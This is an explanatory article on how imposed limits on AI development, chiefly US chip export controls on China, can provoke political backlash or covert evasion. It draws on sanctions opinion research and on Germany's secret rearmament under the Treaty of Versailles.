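# Backlash against, and secret evasion of, imposed restrictions on AI development

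## What is an imposed restriction on AI development, and how can it fail?

An imposed restriction on AI development is a limit that an outside power sets and enforces on a state or company that did not freely agree to it. In the study of sanctions, the outside power is called the sender and the state or company is called the target. The best-known case is the United States' use of export controls since October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad without a licence. An imposed restriction can fail in two ways. It can strengthen the people in the target country who want to press ahead with AI development, or the target can continue that development in secret.

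Restrictions on AI development vary in how far the restricted state consents to them. The most consensual is a freely negotiated agreement, such as the treaties some researchers have proposed, under which the leading AI powers would all cap the models they train. A government may also agree under pressure, because refusing would leave it worse off. The nearest existing example is the export controls that the Netherlands and Japan, home to some of the main makers of chipmaking machines, announced in March 2023 after an American campaign to win them over, according to *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a study from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that campaign was persuasion and how much was pressure. In unilateral denial, one state withholds what another needs without seeking its agreement, as the United States did with chips.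 Force, included here as a proposal, involves the least consent. Some strategists argue that a state should sabotage, and in the last resort bomb, the data centres of a rival that comes close to a dangerous system.

The steps overlap, because a weak state that signs a treaty under threat of sanctions has agreed only formally and may behave much like a state that never signed. But a government that cheats on a treaty still breaks its own commitment, whereas one that evades an export control breaks only another country's law, which it never agreed to follow.

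### Why chips are the usual lever

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Governments that want to restrain them mostly restrict compute, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why. Training a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, so the work is hard to hide. (Colossus, a system that the American developer xAI built in 2024, had 200,000 chips.) Sellers can also withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anybody with a copy of an algorithm or a trained model can make another. Officials can count chips and measure what each one does. A few firms also dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits.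 One company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Nvidia, an American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of total AI compute by Epoch AI's count.

Compute is easy to detect once it is running in a large data centre, but the chip shipments that filled the data centre are much harder to spot. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, point out that chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and difficult to install, whereas factories make millions of chips, which smugglers can easily conceal.

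Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that developers used most in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The conversion uses chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. The sales figures are also estimates, and for most of them the high end is about twice the low end.

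Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e of AI compute had been sold by the end of 2025, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably holding fewer than 4 million. A sender that tracked 99% of the total could still miss 200,000 H100e, enough for a very large training system. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

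### The American rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export licensing within the US Department of Commerce, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022. The rule required sellers to get a licence to send China any chip above a set performance, or any computer containing one. It also required licences for goods for supercomputers in China, certain equipment for making advanced chips there, and help from Americans with that production. It covered some foreign-made products whose makers relied on American technology. The Bureau would review most applications under a "presumption of denial". It called the chip control "unilateral" and promised to replace it with a multilateral one if an international export-control regime agreed on it.

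The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two tests. The chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers reaches exactly 4,800. A designer could keep the full computing speed, slow the connection between chips to below 600 gigabytes a second, and stay outside the rule.

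The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap a year later. The Bureau dropped the connection test, kept the 4,800 line under the name "total processing performance", and added a second test for data-centre chips that score at least 1,600. These chips come under the strictest controls if their "performance density", broadly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A data-centre chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. On 800 square millimetres, its density is 2.5, which is below both the licence line and a lower band for which exporters could notify the government and wait up to 25 days for an answer. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800, over three times the 4,800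 line. The think tank IFP puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the thresholds, so it must be using the 1,600 figure.

The 2023 changes also extended the licence requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, wherever it took delivery. The Bureau also required licences for exports to more countries, with a presumption of approval, after reports of diversion, meaning the movement of controlled goods from a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one.

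In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rules on military and human-rights grounds, saying China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions, and to watch its own citizens. In the Bureau's announcement of the 2023 package, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo again spoke of a "clear focus on military applications". CSIS read the policy more broadly. In its reading, earlier controls had let China advance as long as it stayed behind the United States, while the new ones applied to every buyer in China. The Biden administration also meant to keep the thresholds fixed as the rest of the world advanced, so that the gap would grow.

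Whether a restriction has failed depends on which of these aims it is judged against. A few thousand smuggled chips might be plenty for a weapons laboratory but would make little difference in a contest between national industries.

The sender can also choose to end a restriction, which is different from backlash or evasion. Washington tightened the controls again in December 2024 and blacklisted dozens more Chinese entities in March 2025. But by early 2026 it was moving to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

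### Backlash, evasion and their neighbours

Counter-mobilisation is the political, economic or industrial effort that a restriction provokes against itself. A government may win support by standing up to the foreign government behind the restriction, or spend heavily on making the forbidden goods at home. Covert evasion is breaking a restriction while hiding the breach. Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS cite reports that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, used shell companies to obtain about 2 million chiplets (the pieces of a processor) from TSMC for its own AI chips. TSMC halted production for the shell companies when it discovered the deception.

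Lawful avoidance differs from evasion in that the target obeys a rule's wording while escaping its purpose. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20, a weakened chip, to fit under the thresholds. Chinese customers may also generally rent chips in data centres outside China, as Epoch AI notes, subject to restrictions on use and checks against sanctions lists. Whether a rental is lawful can depend on the use and on what the seller knows. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A sender can end lawful avoidance by rewriting the rule, as the Bureau did in 2023, but a new threshold does little to stop smugglers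 who were already ignoring the old one.

In open defiance, the restricted party breaks the restriction without hiding it. The party that imposed the restriction then knows about the breach and has to decide whether to act on it. Germany moved from evasion to open defiance in March 1935, when its government announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade.

Evasion and backlash can each lead to the other. In the case of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, the discovery of its evasion led to a much harsher restriction, which helped change China's national policy. ZTE had sold Iran equipment containing American chips, in breach of US sanctions. According to CSIS, American authorities caught it in 2016, and it pleaded guilty and paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2017, but then broke the terms of the settlement. In April 2018 the United States cut it off from American chips. Production stopped,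 and the company was close to bankruptcy until President Trump intervened at Xi Jinping's request. Within months, a newspaper of China's science ministry was publishing a list of 35 technologies that foreigners controlled, and Xi was speaking of a forced march to self-reliance, the replacement of foreign technology with China's own. In 2019 the state renewed its main chip fund with $35 billion, up from $21 billion in 2014.

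Backlash could also encourage evasion, though this is harder to document. Once a government treats dependence on foreign chips as a national danger, a trader who obtains some is serving the country, and there is state money to pay him. The ZTE record does not show this happening. CSIS found that after 2018, Chinese companies with heavy government finance stockpiled chips and machines far beyond their current needs. Most of that was legal unless a particular control already applied. When critics complained about the abrupt start of the 2022 rule, the Bureau answered that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stock up.

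Backlash and secret evasion can each happen without the other. A company may smuggle chips for profit, or because its engineers need them, without the public knowing or caring. China's official reaction to the October 2022 rule looked muted for some months. The government protested, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, and, according to press reports, planned more than a trillion yuan ($143 billion) in subsidies and then put the plan on hold. That muted reaction is not evidence of whether smuggling took place. A furious government may also put all its effort into domestic factories and break no rules.

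### What would count as evidence

Useful evidence of counter-mobilisation is a dated change of course, such as a new budget, a new law, a shift in votes or a change in what state buyers may purchase, preferably one that the people responsible attribute to the restriction. Timing alone proves little, because the target might have done the same thing anyway. China had already published a roadmap in September 2015 that aimed to replace imports in key industries by 2025. A senior American official, rating the intensity of China's effort to do without American and allied technology on a scale of one to ten, told CSIS that even before October 2022 "China was already an eleven". The official had a policy to defend, so the remark is weaker evidence than the roadmap.

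Shivakumar and colleagues disagree and credit the controls with prompting an "all-out" national effort. But Huawei, their main example, began to reduce its reliance on American technology after Washington cut it off in 2019, before the 2022 rule. Much of this dispute is about which baseline to use, because the 2022 rule may have added little to an effort already under way, while American restrictions since 2018 may together have added a great deal.

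Covert evasion leaves different evidence: indictments, seizures, and restricted components found in products that should not contain them. The 2025 guidance lists weaker signs for sellers, such as a customer who bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or a data centre that cannot show it has the power and cooling to run what it has ordered. These signs justify questions but do not prove evasion, since a customer may simply be new to the market. The number of exposed cases is also a poor measure of total evasion, because a rise in prosecutions can mean more smuggling or better policing. Shivakumar and colleagues argue that because the known cases came to light by chance, there is probably more smuggling that has not been detected. That inference is reasonable, but it does not show how much there is, so published estimates of smuggled compute have to rely on modelling.

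Even a good estimate of smuggling doesn't show how well a ban works unless it is compared with what the target would have bought openly. If a country would have bought a million H100e on the open market but smuggles in 100,000 under a ban, the ban has cut its foreign supply by 90%. If it would have bought only 100,000, the same amount of smuggling means the ban has not reduced its supply at all.

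## Do people rally behind a government under foreign pressure?

A rally effect is a rise in support for a government, or for its hardliners, caused by foreign pressure. The classic account is *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967) by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, which sketches a general theory of sanctions with examples from Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Britain and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Rhodesia after its white minority government, under Ian Smith, declared independence from Britain in November 1965.

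Galtung argued that economic hardship imposed from outside can unite the people who share it. He thought it naive to assume, as people who design sanctions often have, that suffering citizens will blame their leaders and force them to change course or leave office. He was writing while the sanctions on Rhodesia were still in force and admitted that crucial source material was missing, so his article illustrates a theory but doesn't really test it. Ian Smith's government held out until 1979, when sanctions, a guerrilla war and diplomatic pressure together brought it to a settlement. The people who had closed ranks were mainly the white minority, who held the political power.

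Galtung later described the same effect in Serbia. In *Economic sanctions*, written in 1993 and edited in 2006, he argued that the UN Security Council's sanctions had unified the population where Slobodan Milošević's regime might have failed to. The democratic opposition disagreed bitterly with the regime about violence but agreed that the sanctions were unjust. Galtung relied on observation and conversations in the region, which can show that some opponents of the regime held this view but not how many.

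### Three ways a rally could come about

The simplest way foreign pressure can cause a rally is through blame. When a restriction raises prices or closes a factory, the people who lose by it look for someone responsible. The country that imposed the restriction has usually said publicly that it meant to cause the loss, so the target's government can blame that country for the hardship, and for some that the government caused itself. But a rally also requires people to support their own government more, and anger at a foreign power doesn't automatically lead to that, since people can resent both.

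A government can also use the threat to discredit its critics. Once sanctions are imposed, an opposition politician who calls for a change of policy is asking for the same thing as a hostile power, so the government can call him disloyal. He may fall silent, or condemn the sanctions to prove his patriotism. Either way the country looks more united, even if nobody has changed their mind. Governments can also stage unity. Hellmeier and Weidmann (2019) argue in *Pulling the Strings?* that modern autocrats use mass pro-government rallies strategically, contrary to the older view that dictatorships rely on apathy. Large pro-government crowds are therefore weak evidence of a rally effect.

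The third mechanism works through firms. When sanctions shut out foreign competitors, local producers gain customers and build factories that may be profitable only while the competitors stay away. The owners then have a reason to oppose any settlement that would bring imports back. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) discussed the blockade of Rhodesia using theories of import substitution, the replacement of imports with goods made at home. They thought a totally effective blockade would have made the economy collapse, but nobody could impose one on a country that bordered South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique. A leaky blockade probably suits local manufacturers best, because rival products become scarce while machines and materials still get in. Chinese chip designers are in a somewhat similar position when American law keeps Nvidia's best products out of their home market.

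There is much less evidence for this mechanism than for blame. Opinion surveys cover the public, not factory owners, and the growth of an industry under sanctions doesn't show that its owners lobbied for defiance.

### Experiments in Russia and Venezuela

Approval ratings can't show whether sanctions cause a rally, because the act that provoked the sanctions may itself have been popular. Vladimir Putin's ratings stayed very high after the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on Russia in 2014, despite a weak economy, and critics of sanctions took this as proof that the sanctions had backfired. But Russia had just annexed Crimea, and the annexation may have kept his ratings high.

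Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, tried to separate the two with a survey experiment, in which a randomly chosen group of respondents receives a piece of information before everyone answers the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference.

In November 2016, Frye asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Russians how much they supported the country's leadership, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average support was 3.52 among respondents who heard no reminder of sanctions, 3.40 among those reminded of the American sanctions, and 3.46 among those reminded of the European ones. Neither reminder made a discernible difference. In January 2017, with 1,600 respondents, average support was 3.59 without a reminder and 3.71 with the American one, a difference that could also easily be chance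 (p = 0.24). The two American results cancel out, but they don't exclude a small rally. A p-value of 0.24 on a difference of 0.12 implies a margin of error of about 0.2 in each direction, so the January survey is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.3.

Support rose more when interviewers said that the United States had imposed the sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea. Average support for the leadership was then 3.95 on a five-point scale, 0.36 above the baseline. Frye calls this 36 percentage points, but it is about a third of one point on the scale. He concludes that Russians were rallying behind the annexation and not in reaction to the sanctions. But the interviewers mentioned both, so some of the rise could have come from anger at being punished for something that respondents were proud of.

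Frye's respondents turned against the United States, which had imposed sanctions, but did not rally behind their own government. In November 2016, the reminder of sanctions cut average support for the United States from 2.10 to 1.92, and the second survey gave similar results. The later journal article, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion* (Frye 2019), reports that information about sanctions led some groups to withdraw support from the Russian government, the opposite of a rally, though Frye doesn't claim that this was the general reaction. In *Are sanctions pushing Russians to rally around the flag?* he found little evidence that sanctions had moved Russians either towards their leaders or against them.

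A weakness of the design is that Russians had already lived under the sanctions for more than two years. If a rally began in 2014 and lasted, it would have raised reported support in every group, including the one that heard no reminder, so comparing the groups would not have revealed it. Frye tested only whether reminding people of the sanctions raised their support when they were interviewed.

Sejersen (2020), in *Winning Hearts and Minds with Economic Sanctions?*, asked whether the sender's framing of sanctions on Venezuela could prevent a rally behind the government. Moderates and opposition supporters were more willing to back targeted sanctions, by which he means asset freezes and travel bans on named people or organisations, than conventional ones. He suggests that targeted sanctions can show support for an opposition while keeping the risk of a rally low.

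### Chinese reactions to American restrictions

The most detailed experiments on Chinese opinion concern trade. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three, run between 2019 and 2021, each with about 3,000 internet users who were younger and better educated than the average citizen. Respondents were asked whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, and answered on a scale from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more open trade. Some first read that the United States had been raising its own barriers.

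| Survey | Average without the reminder | Change after the reminder | Share wanting higher barriers, without and with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 6.6 | about −0.7 | 13% and 26% |
| July and August 2019 | about 4.3 | −0.7 | 53% and 68% |
| April and May 2021 | 4.5 | −0.9 | 52% and 70% |

The middle row is for a reminder that the United States had raised barriers against all its main partners. A reminder that it had singled out China lowered support slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance.

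Steinberg and Tan estimate that the wish to retaliate against the United States explains only a small part of the fall in support for trade, and that most of it reflected less enthusiasm for open trade with any country. They compare this with Xi Jinping's statement that protectionism was "forcing us to adopt a self-reliant approach". In parallel experiments on technology in the first two surveys, respondents who had read about American restrictions on high-tech products were much less likely to favour cooperation with foreign technology firms. This suggests that a public backlash against chip restrictions may also affect firms from countries that had no part in them.

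The experiments show a shift towards policies that would support counter-mobilisation. They don't measure a rally in the strict sense, because a respondent who wants higher tariffs may think no better of the Communist Party than before.

In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) describe a randomised online experiment in which they reminded Chinese internet users either of the competition with the United States in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Both reminders made respondents more willing to share personal data with private companies, and more inclined to see data as a key input for Chinese firms developing AI. The effect was strongest among men and people with a college education, which the researchers attribute to nationalism. If people acted on those answers, a restriction on one input to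 AI would slightly increase the supply of another. But the experiment measured only stated willingness, and people can easily say yes in a survey without going on to share their data.

*Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults, taken between October 2025 and January 2026 for the Carter Center and Emory University. When asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chip exports, 40% preferred limiting exports of rare earths, a group of metals whose supply China dominates. Another 35% preferred investing more in China's own chip industry, 21% chose getting around the restrictions through third countries, and 4% chose negotiation. More generally, 62% wanted their government to retaliate if the United States started a trade war, even if retaliating hurt China's economy.

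About one in five put evasion first, which suggests that it carries little stigma, although that figure leaves out anyone who ranked it second. The poll had no comparison group, so it can't show that chip controls caused any of these attitudes. Most respondents (57%) also expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement eventually, so they were not committed to permanent confrontation.

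Gueorguiev's surveys in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* link hawkishness, which he defines as pessimism about cooperation, more to internal factors than to foreign pressure. His respondents were also less emotional than Chinese social media would suggest. These findings are compatible with the experiments, because a reminder of American policy may move the average answer by most of a point while upbringing, ideology and trust in the government still account for most of the differences between citizens.

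### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Comparisons across countries help explain why a rally appears in some cases and not others. Grauvogel and von Soest (2015), in *Sanctions can be counter-productive in instigating democratic reform in authoritarian regimes*, drew on cases from 1990 to 2011 and found that sanctions strengthen an authoritarian regime if it manages to build them into its claim to rule. They analysed 120 episodes of sanctions in the underlying working paper using fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which involves scoring how fully each case meets each condition, then looking for the combinations of conditions that accompany an outcome. The method doesn't yield an average effect size. Rallies were most frequent when sanctions hit the whole population, the regime already had strong claims to legitimacy, and the country had few links with the sender of the sanctions.

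American chip controls on China only partly match this profile. The Chinese government has strong claims to legitimacy based on economic growth and national revival, but the controls are far from comprehensive and the two economies are still closely linked. Sejersen describes a range of sanctions, from measures against named individuals, through bans on particular goods, to full trade embargoes. Chip controls fall somewhere in the middle, and they hurt AI developers and chipmakers long before they hurt households.

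It matters who sanctions hurt, but not always in the way Galtung's theory would predict. Frye thinks Russians may not have rallied in 2014 because that year's sanctions were narrowly targeted, which left the Kremlin little public suffering to cite. Yet in *Few Russians Are Anxious about Western Sanctions*, Sullivan, Smeltz and colleagues found that in a later survey, after much heavier Western sanctions, Russians who felt some economic strain were more likely to want Moscow to enter peace negotiations. The strain may have made them readier to compromise, or people who already wanted peace may have been more inclined to notice it. We can't tell which from a survey of this kind.

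Which government applied the pressure made little difference in the experiments. Russians reacted similarly to reminders of American and European sanctions, and Chinese respondents reacted similarly to American protectionism under Donald Trump and under Joe Biden. Steinberg and Tan also found that support for open trade fell in Argentina, where they surveyed 1,216 people shortly after Trump announced tariffs on Argentine steel and aluminium. International rules softened the reaction somewhat. In the second Chinese survey, respondents who also read that retaliatory tariffs would break World Trade Organization rules were 0.4 of a point more favourable to open trade than those who read only about American barriers. China had joined the organisation voluntarily, so the result gives some support to the idea that people accept limits more readily when their own country has agreed to them.

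People also react to what the sender is asking for. Russians responded far more to the annexation of Crimea, which most of them regarded as a national achievement, than to the sanctions. In the Arab Barometer surveys of 2010 to 2019, people in countries under sanctions meant to promote democracy were less inclined to call democracy suitable for their own country. People under sanctions with other aims didn't show that reaction. The comparison is fragile because only a handful of Arab states were under democracy sanctions, and several of those were collapsing or in a civil war. The target's public might agree with an AI restriction that the sender justifies by military risk, but is unlikely to agree with one it sees as a plan to keep the country behind. American policy since 2022 can be read either way.

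The evidence is mixed on how much the reaction in authoritarian states depends on control of the news. Propaganda may well have added to the reaction, but it wasn't necessary for it. The Arab surveys found a stronger reaction where schools and media carried more patriotic content. In China, heavy consumers of news generally reacted to the reminders no more strongly than other people did, except to the version in which the United States had singled out China. In two of the three surveys, people who followed the news closely and saw no reminder were more favourable to open trade than others. This fits the coverage in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which backed retaliation during the worst of the dispute in 2019 but kept praising free trade.

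### A burst of approval or a lasting gain for hardliners

Survey experiments can show which way opinion moves, but not whether the change lasts a month, because they record answers given minutes after a reminder of foreign pressure. Lasting changes aren't much easier to measure after real events. After President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011, Chinese citizens with above-average patriotism became over 11 percentage points more likely to describe their country as democratic, but that figure covers only the five days after the meeting. Hostility to the country applying the pressure can also fade when the pressure does. In January 2017, Frye told one group of Russians that many experts expected Trump to weaken the sanctions, and this group rated the United States more favourably than people who had heard nothing.

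The Chinese trade surveys contain one hint of a longer-lasting effect. Among respondents who saw no reminder, support for open trade dropped by about 2 points between April and the summer of 2019. In those months Washington raised tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods and cut Huawei off from American suppliers. Nearly two years later, support was still about 2 points below its original level. This drop is more than twice as large as any the reminders produced. The surveys used different volunteers each time, and the pandemic came between the second and the third, so the restrictions may not explain the whole drop. Even so, it is the best sign in this evidence that foreign pressure can shift opinion for years, though the surveys measured opinion about trade policy, not about the government.

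Grauvogel and von Soest studied whether authoritarian rule survived, a more durable outcome than approval. But a regime can survive under moderates or hardliners, and their result doesn't distinguish between the two. Sanctions could even work against hardliners. According to Sejersen, senders tend to put targeted sanctions on the members of a regime whom they see as champions of the disputed policy, hoping the leadership will purge them. This describes senders' expectations and doesn't show whether leaders act that way.

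Showing that hardliners made a lasting gain requires tracking who won and lost office over several years. This is hard in a one-party state, where most of the contest for office is hidden. Germany after 1919 held competitive elections under an imposed peace, so historians at least have vote counts to work from.

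## What did the Treaty of Versailles provoke in Germany, and how did Germany rearm in secret?

The victors of the First World War set out to disarm Germany through the Treaty of Versailles, which German delegates signed on 28 June 1919 under threat of renewed war. German governments evaded its military clauses for most of the next sixteen years, and in January 1933 Adolf Hitler, who had campaigned against the treaty from the start of his political career, became chancellor. Versailles has therefore become a standard example of an imposed limit that both provoked a backlash and was secretly evaded. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a UN study of how victors control the weapons of defeated states, begins with it. But the evasion and the backlash were further apart in time than they seem. German officers began evading the treaty when the Nazis were a small Bavarian party, and most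 Nazi voters began supporting the party after the Allied inspectors had left Germany.

### The terms of 1919

The treaty capped the German army at 100,000 men, including 4,000 officers, and dissolved the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, part of the US State Department's annotated text of the treaty, also covers the bargaining beforehand. The German delegation offered to accept the main ideas of the disarmament clauses if Germany could join the League of Nations at once, if other states abolished conscription within two years, and if the League alone supervised disarmament. The Allies insisted that Germany disarm first and unconditionally, but called this a first step towards a general reduction of armaments. No general reduction followed. German governments kept complaining about this until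 1935, and the complaint served them well because it was partly true.

Germany could keep a navy of 15,000 men with six outdated battleships, but no submarines. It could have no air force, tanks or poison gas, and could make arms only in factories the Allies had approved.

Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, for the army, the navy and the air, were responsible for checking that Germany complied with the treaty's military terms. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, inspectors could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished and demand any document they needed. Germany paid the commissions' full cost, about 29 million gold marks. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, stayed for seven years. Time's *Momentous Transition*, written as the commission left, reported that it had some 200 Allied officers, each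 with his own car and German chauffeur.

The inspectors oversaw the destruction of a huge quantity of weapons. The Office of the Historian's *Chapter II.—Armament, munitions and material* reproduces a German list of about 6 million rifles and carbines, 130,000 machine guns, 15,700 fighters and bombers, and 315 submarines. The figures come from Hitler's speech of 16 March 1935, the day he announced conscription. He wanted to show that Germany had disarmed while its neighbours had not, so he had reason to exaggerate. Even if the true numbers were half as large, Germany had lost the means to fight another great power.

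### Hidden soldiers, foreign workshops and secret funds

The German army hid weapons and supported illegal units from the outset, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*. In the first years after the war, the government backed volunteer militias, which helped it put down communist risings and gave it reserves beyond the treaty's limit of 100,000 men. The Allies demanded their abolition, and the government banned most of them in May 1921. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the Reichswehr, the legal army, then formed the "Black Reichswehr", with an estimated 50,000 to 80,000 men. Chancellor Joseph Wirth supported it. The army dissolved it in late 1923 after some of its members attempted a putsch. The General Staff meanwhile continued under the name Truppenamt, or "Troop Office".

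Germany kept up its knowledge of forbidden weapons mainly through firms abroad. In 1922, German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague, which kept a team of specialists at work and later designed submarines for Finland, Spain and Turkey. A Dutch firm could openly sell submarine designs to Finland, but the German navy was secretly helping to pay for them. The German army bought 50 Fokker fighters in the Netherlands, using a fictitious order from Argentina as cover.

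Those aircraft went to the Soviet Union, which was outside the Versailles settlement and wanted German technical knowledge. The German defence ministry had set up a special section for Soviet cooperation in 1921, which Seeckt approved and Wirth knew about. Its most successful project was a flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, which trained about 120 German fighter pilots between the mid-1920s and 1933. The Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Air clauses* describes a 1926 agreement that allowed at most 36 members of the German army and navy to hold a pilot's licence. A tank school near Kazan, codenamed Kama, operated from 1929 to 1933 and trained a few dozen officers at most. The two armies also ran a gas-testing site from 1928 to 1931. The Soviet government and the German military leadership knew all about these schools, but most German ministers learned of them only later.

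The navy hid its spending in secret funds under Captain Walter Lohmann, who put some of the money into a film company, Phoebus. The funds were exposed when Phoebus went bankrupt in 1927, and the defence minister, Otto Gessler, lost his job over the scandal. The army had already decided that it needed political cover, and in November 1926 Gessler and the service chiefs had told the cabinet about the secret measures and asked it to decide how far to support them. The evasion had started with a few officers, but it became government policy in October 1928, when a cabinet under Hermann Müller adopted a five-year armament programme worth 350 million Reichsmarks. Müller was a Social Democrat, and his party had protested against the evasion two years before. His cabinet paid for the programme from a concealed fund, which officials from the defence ministry, the finance ministry and the state auditors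 supervised without telling parliament.

The first rearmament programme produced little, and in the spring of 1931 the army had ten tanks, all still being tested. A second programme, adopted in 1932, planned for 21 divisions and 150 aircraft at a cost of 484 million Reichsmarks, though the depression had left the government with hardly any money to spend.

Rearmament grew far larger under Hitler. Hjalmar Schacht, the head of the central bank, paid for arms through Mefo, a dummy company that four large arms manufacturers had founded at the government's prompting. Arms makers that delivered goods to the government took payment in six-month bills drawn on Mefo. They could cash the bills at any German bank, which could pass them on to the central bank, so manufacturers received their money while the debt stayed out of the published budget. By 1938 Mefo had issued over 12 billion Reichsmarks of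 these bills, roughly 34 times the cost of the whole 1928 programme. The central bank, the defence ministry and the four firms knew what the bills were for. Foreign governments could see that the factories were getting busier, but not how much debt was funding the work.

Some of Germany's rearmament was lawful avoidance. The treaty allowed replacement battleships of up to 10,000 tons, on the assumption that a ship of that size would be weak. The Office of the Historian's *Section II.—Naval clauses* explains that German designers saved weight with welded hulls and other methods, and fitted the armour and guns of a much more powerful vessel, which foreigners called a "pocket battleship". The designers kept to the tonnage limit and improved the ship in other ways, much as Nvidia later did with chips that fell just below an American threshold. The state airline, founded in 1926, similarly kept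 pilots and aircraft factories in practice without breaking the ban on an air force.

### What the inspectors found, and why they left

The inspectors easily found breaches. In June 1925 the Allies published a Military Control Commission report accusing Germany of obstruction, secret military training of young people, and hiding surplus weapons, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). More than a hundred questions about the army, navy and air clauses were open that month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Section V.—General articles*.

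Germans themselves exposed the Soviet connection, with help from the British press. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* described the German army's cooperation with the Soviet Union. Leading Social Democrats, who had been collecting their own evidence, confronted the chancellor three days later. On 12 December, Allied and German representatives meeting in Geneva agreed to withdraw the Military Control Commission. On 16 December the former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann denounced the secret programme in parliament. The Commission left on schedule on 31 January 1927.

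By then, the Allies wanted reconciliation with Germany more than they wanted compliance, and foreign inspections didn't suit that aim. Germany had accepted its western borders at Locarno in October 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926. The Belgian foreign minister called the Geneva agreement a victory for "the spirit of peace", and the German government also claimed it as a victory, according to a press comment in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. The negotiators had settled more than half of the hundred-odd questions and left the rest, on fortifications and war materials, to diplomats. In the last days, the Allies also let Germany keep some disputed works on its eastern border, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Historic Scene*.

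The Commission's final report said that Germany had quantities of hidden arms, had militarised its police and was giving young people military training in close alliance with the army. It also said that the army had the regulations of a great power's forces and that its training was ultimately preparation for war. Allied governments had this detailed evidence of cheating for six years but kept it from their voters. The passages became public only in November 1933, when a Belgian senator had them published, according to Papers Past's *Germany's Obligations*. A British MP asked that month whether the government would publish the report, which had been in the League's archives since 22 July 1927, and Anthony Eden replied that publication was a matter for the League (Hansard, 1933).

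Detection did have gaps, because the inspectors' rights ended at the German border and they could not visit Lipetsk or The Hague. (Renting chips in a foreign data centre similarly puts an AI developer out of reach of inspectors at home.) After 1927 there were no inspectors to visit German sites either. The League had drawn up its own inspection scheme in 1924, with extensive rights of entry and search. Germany and the other defeated states never gave the assurances of cooperation that the League asked for, and the League never used the scheme in Germany. It dealt with only one case under these rules, after Austrian customs officers on the Hungarian border seized five wagons of machine-gun parts from Italy on 1 January 1928. The League's Council failed to establish where the parts were going and expressed regret at how Hungary had handled the matter.

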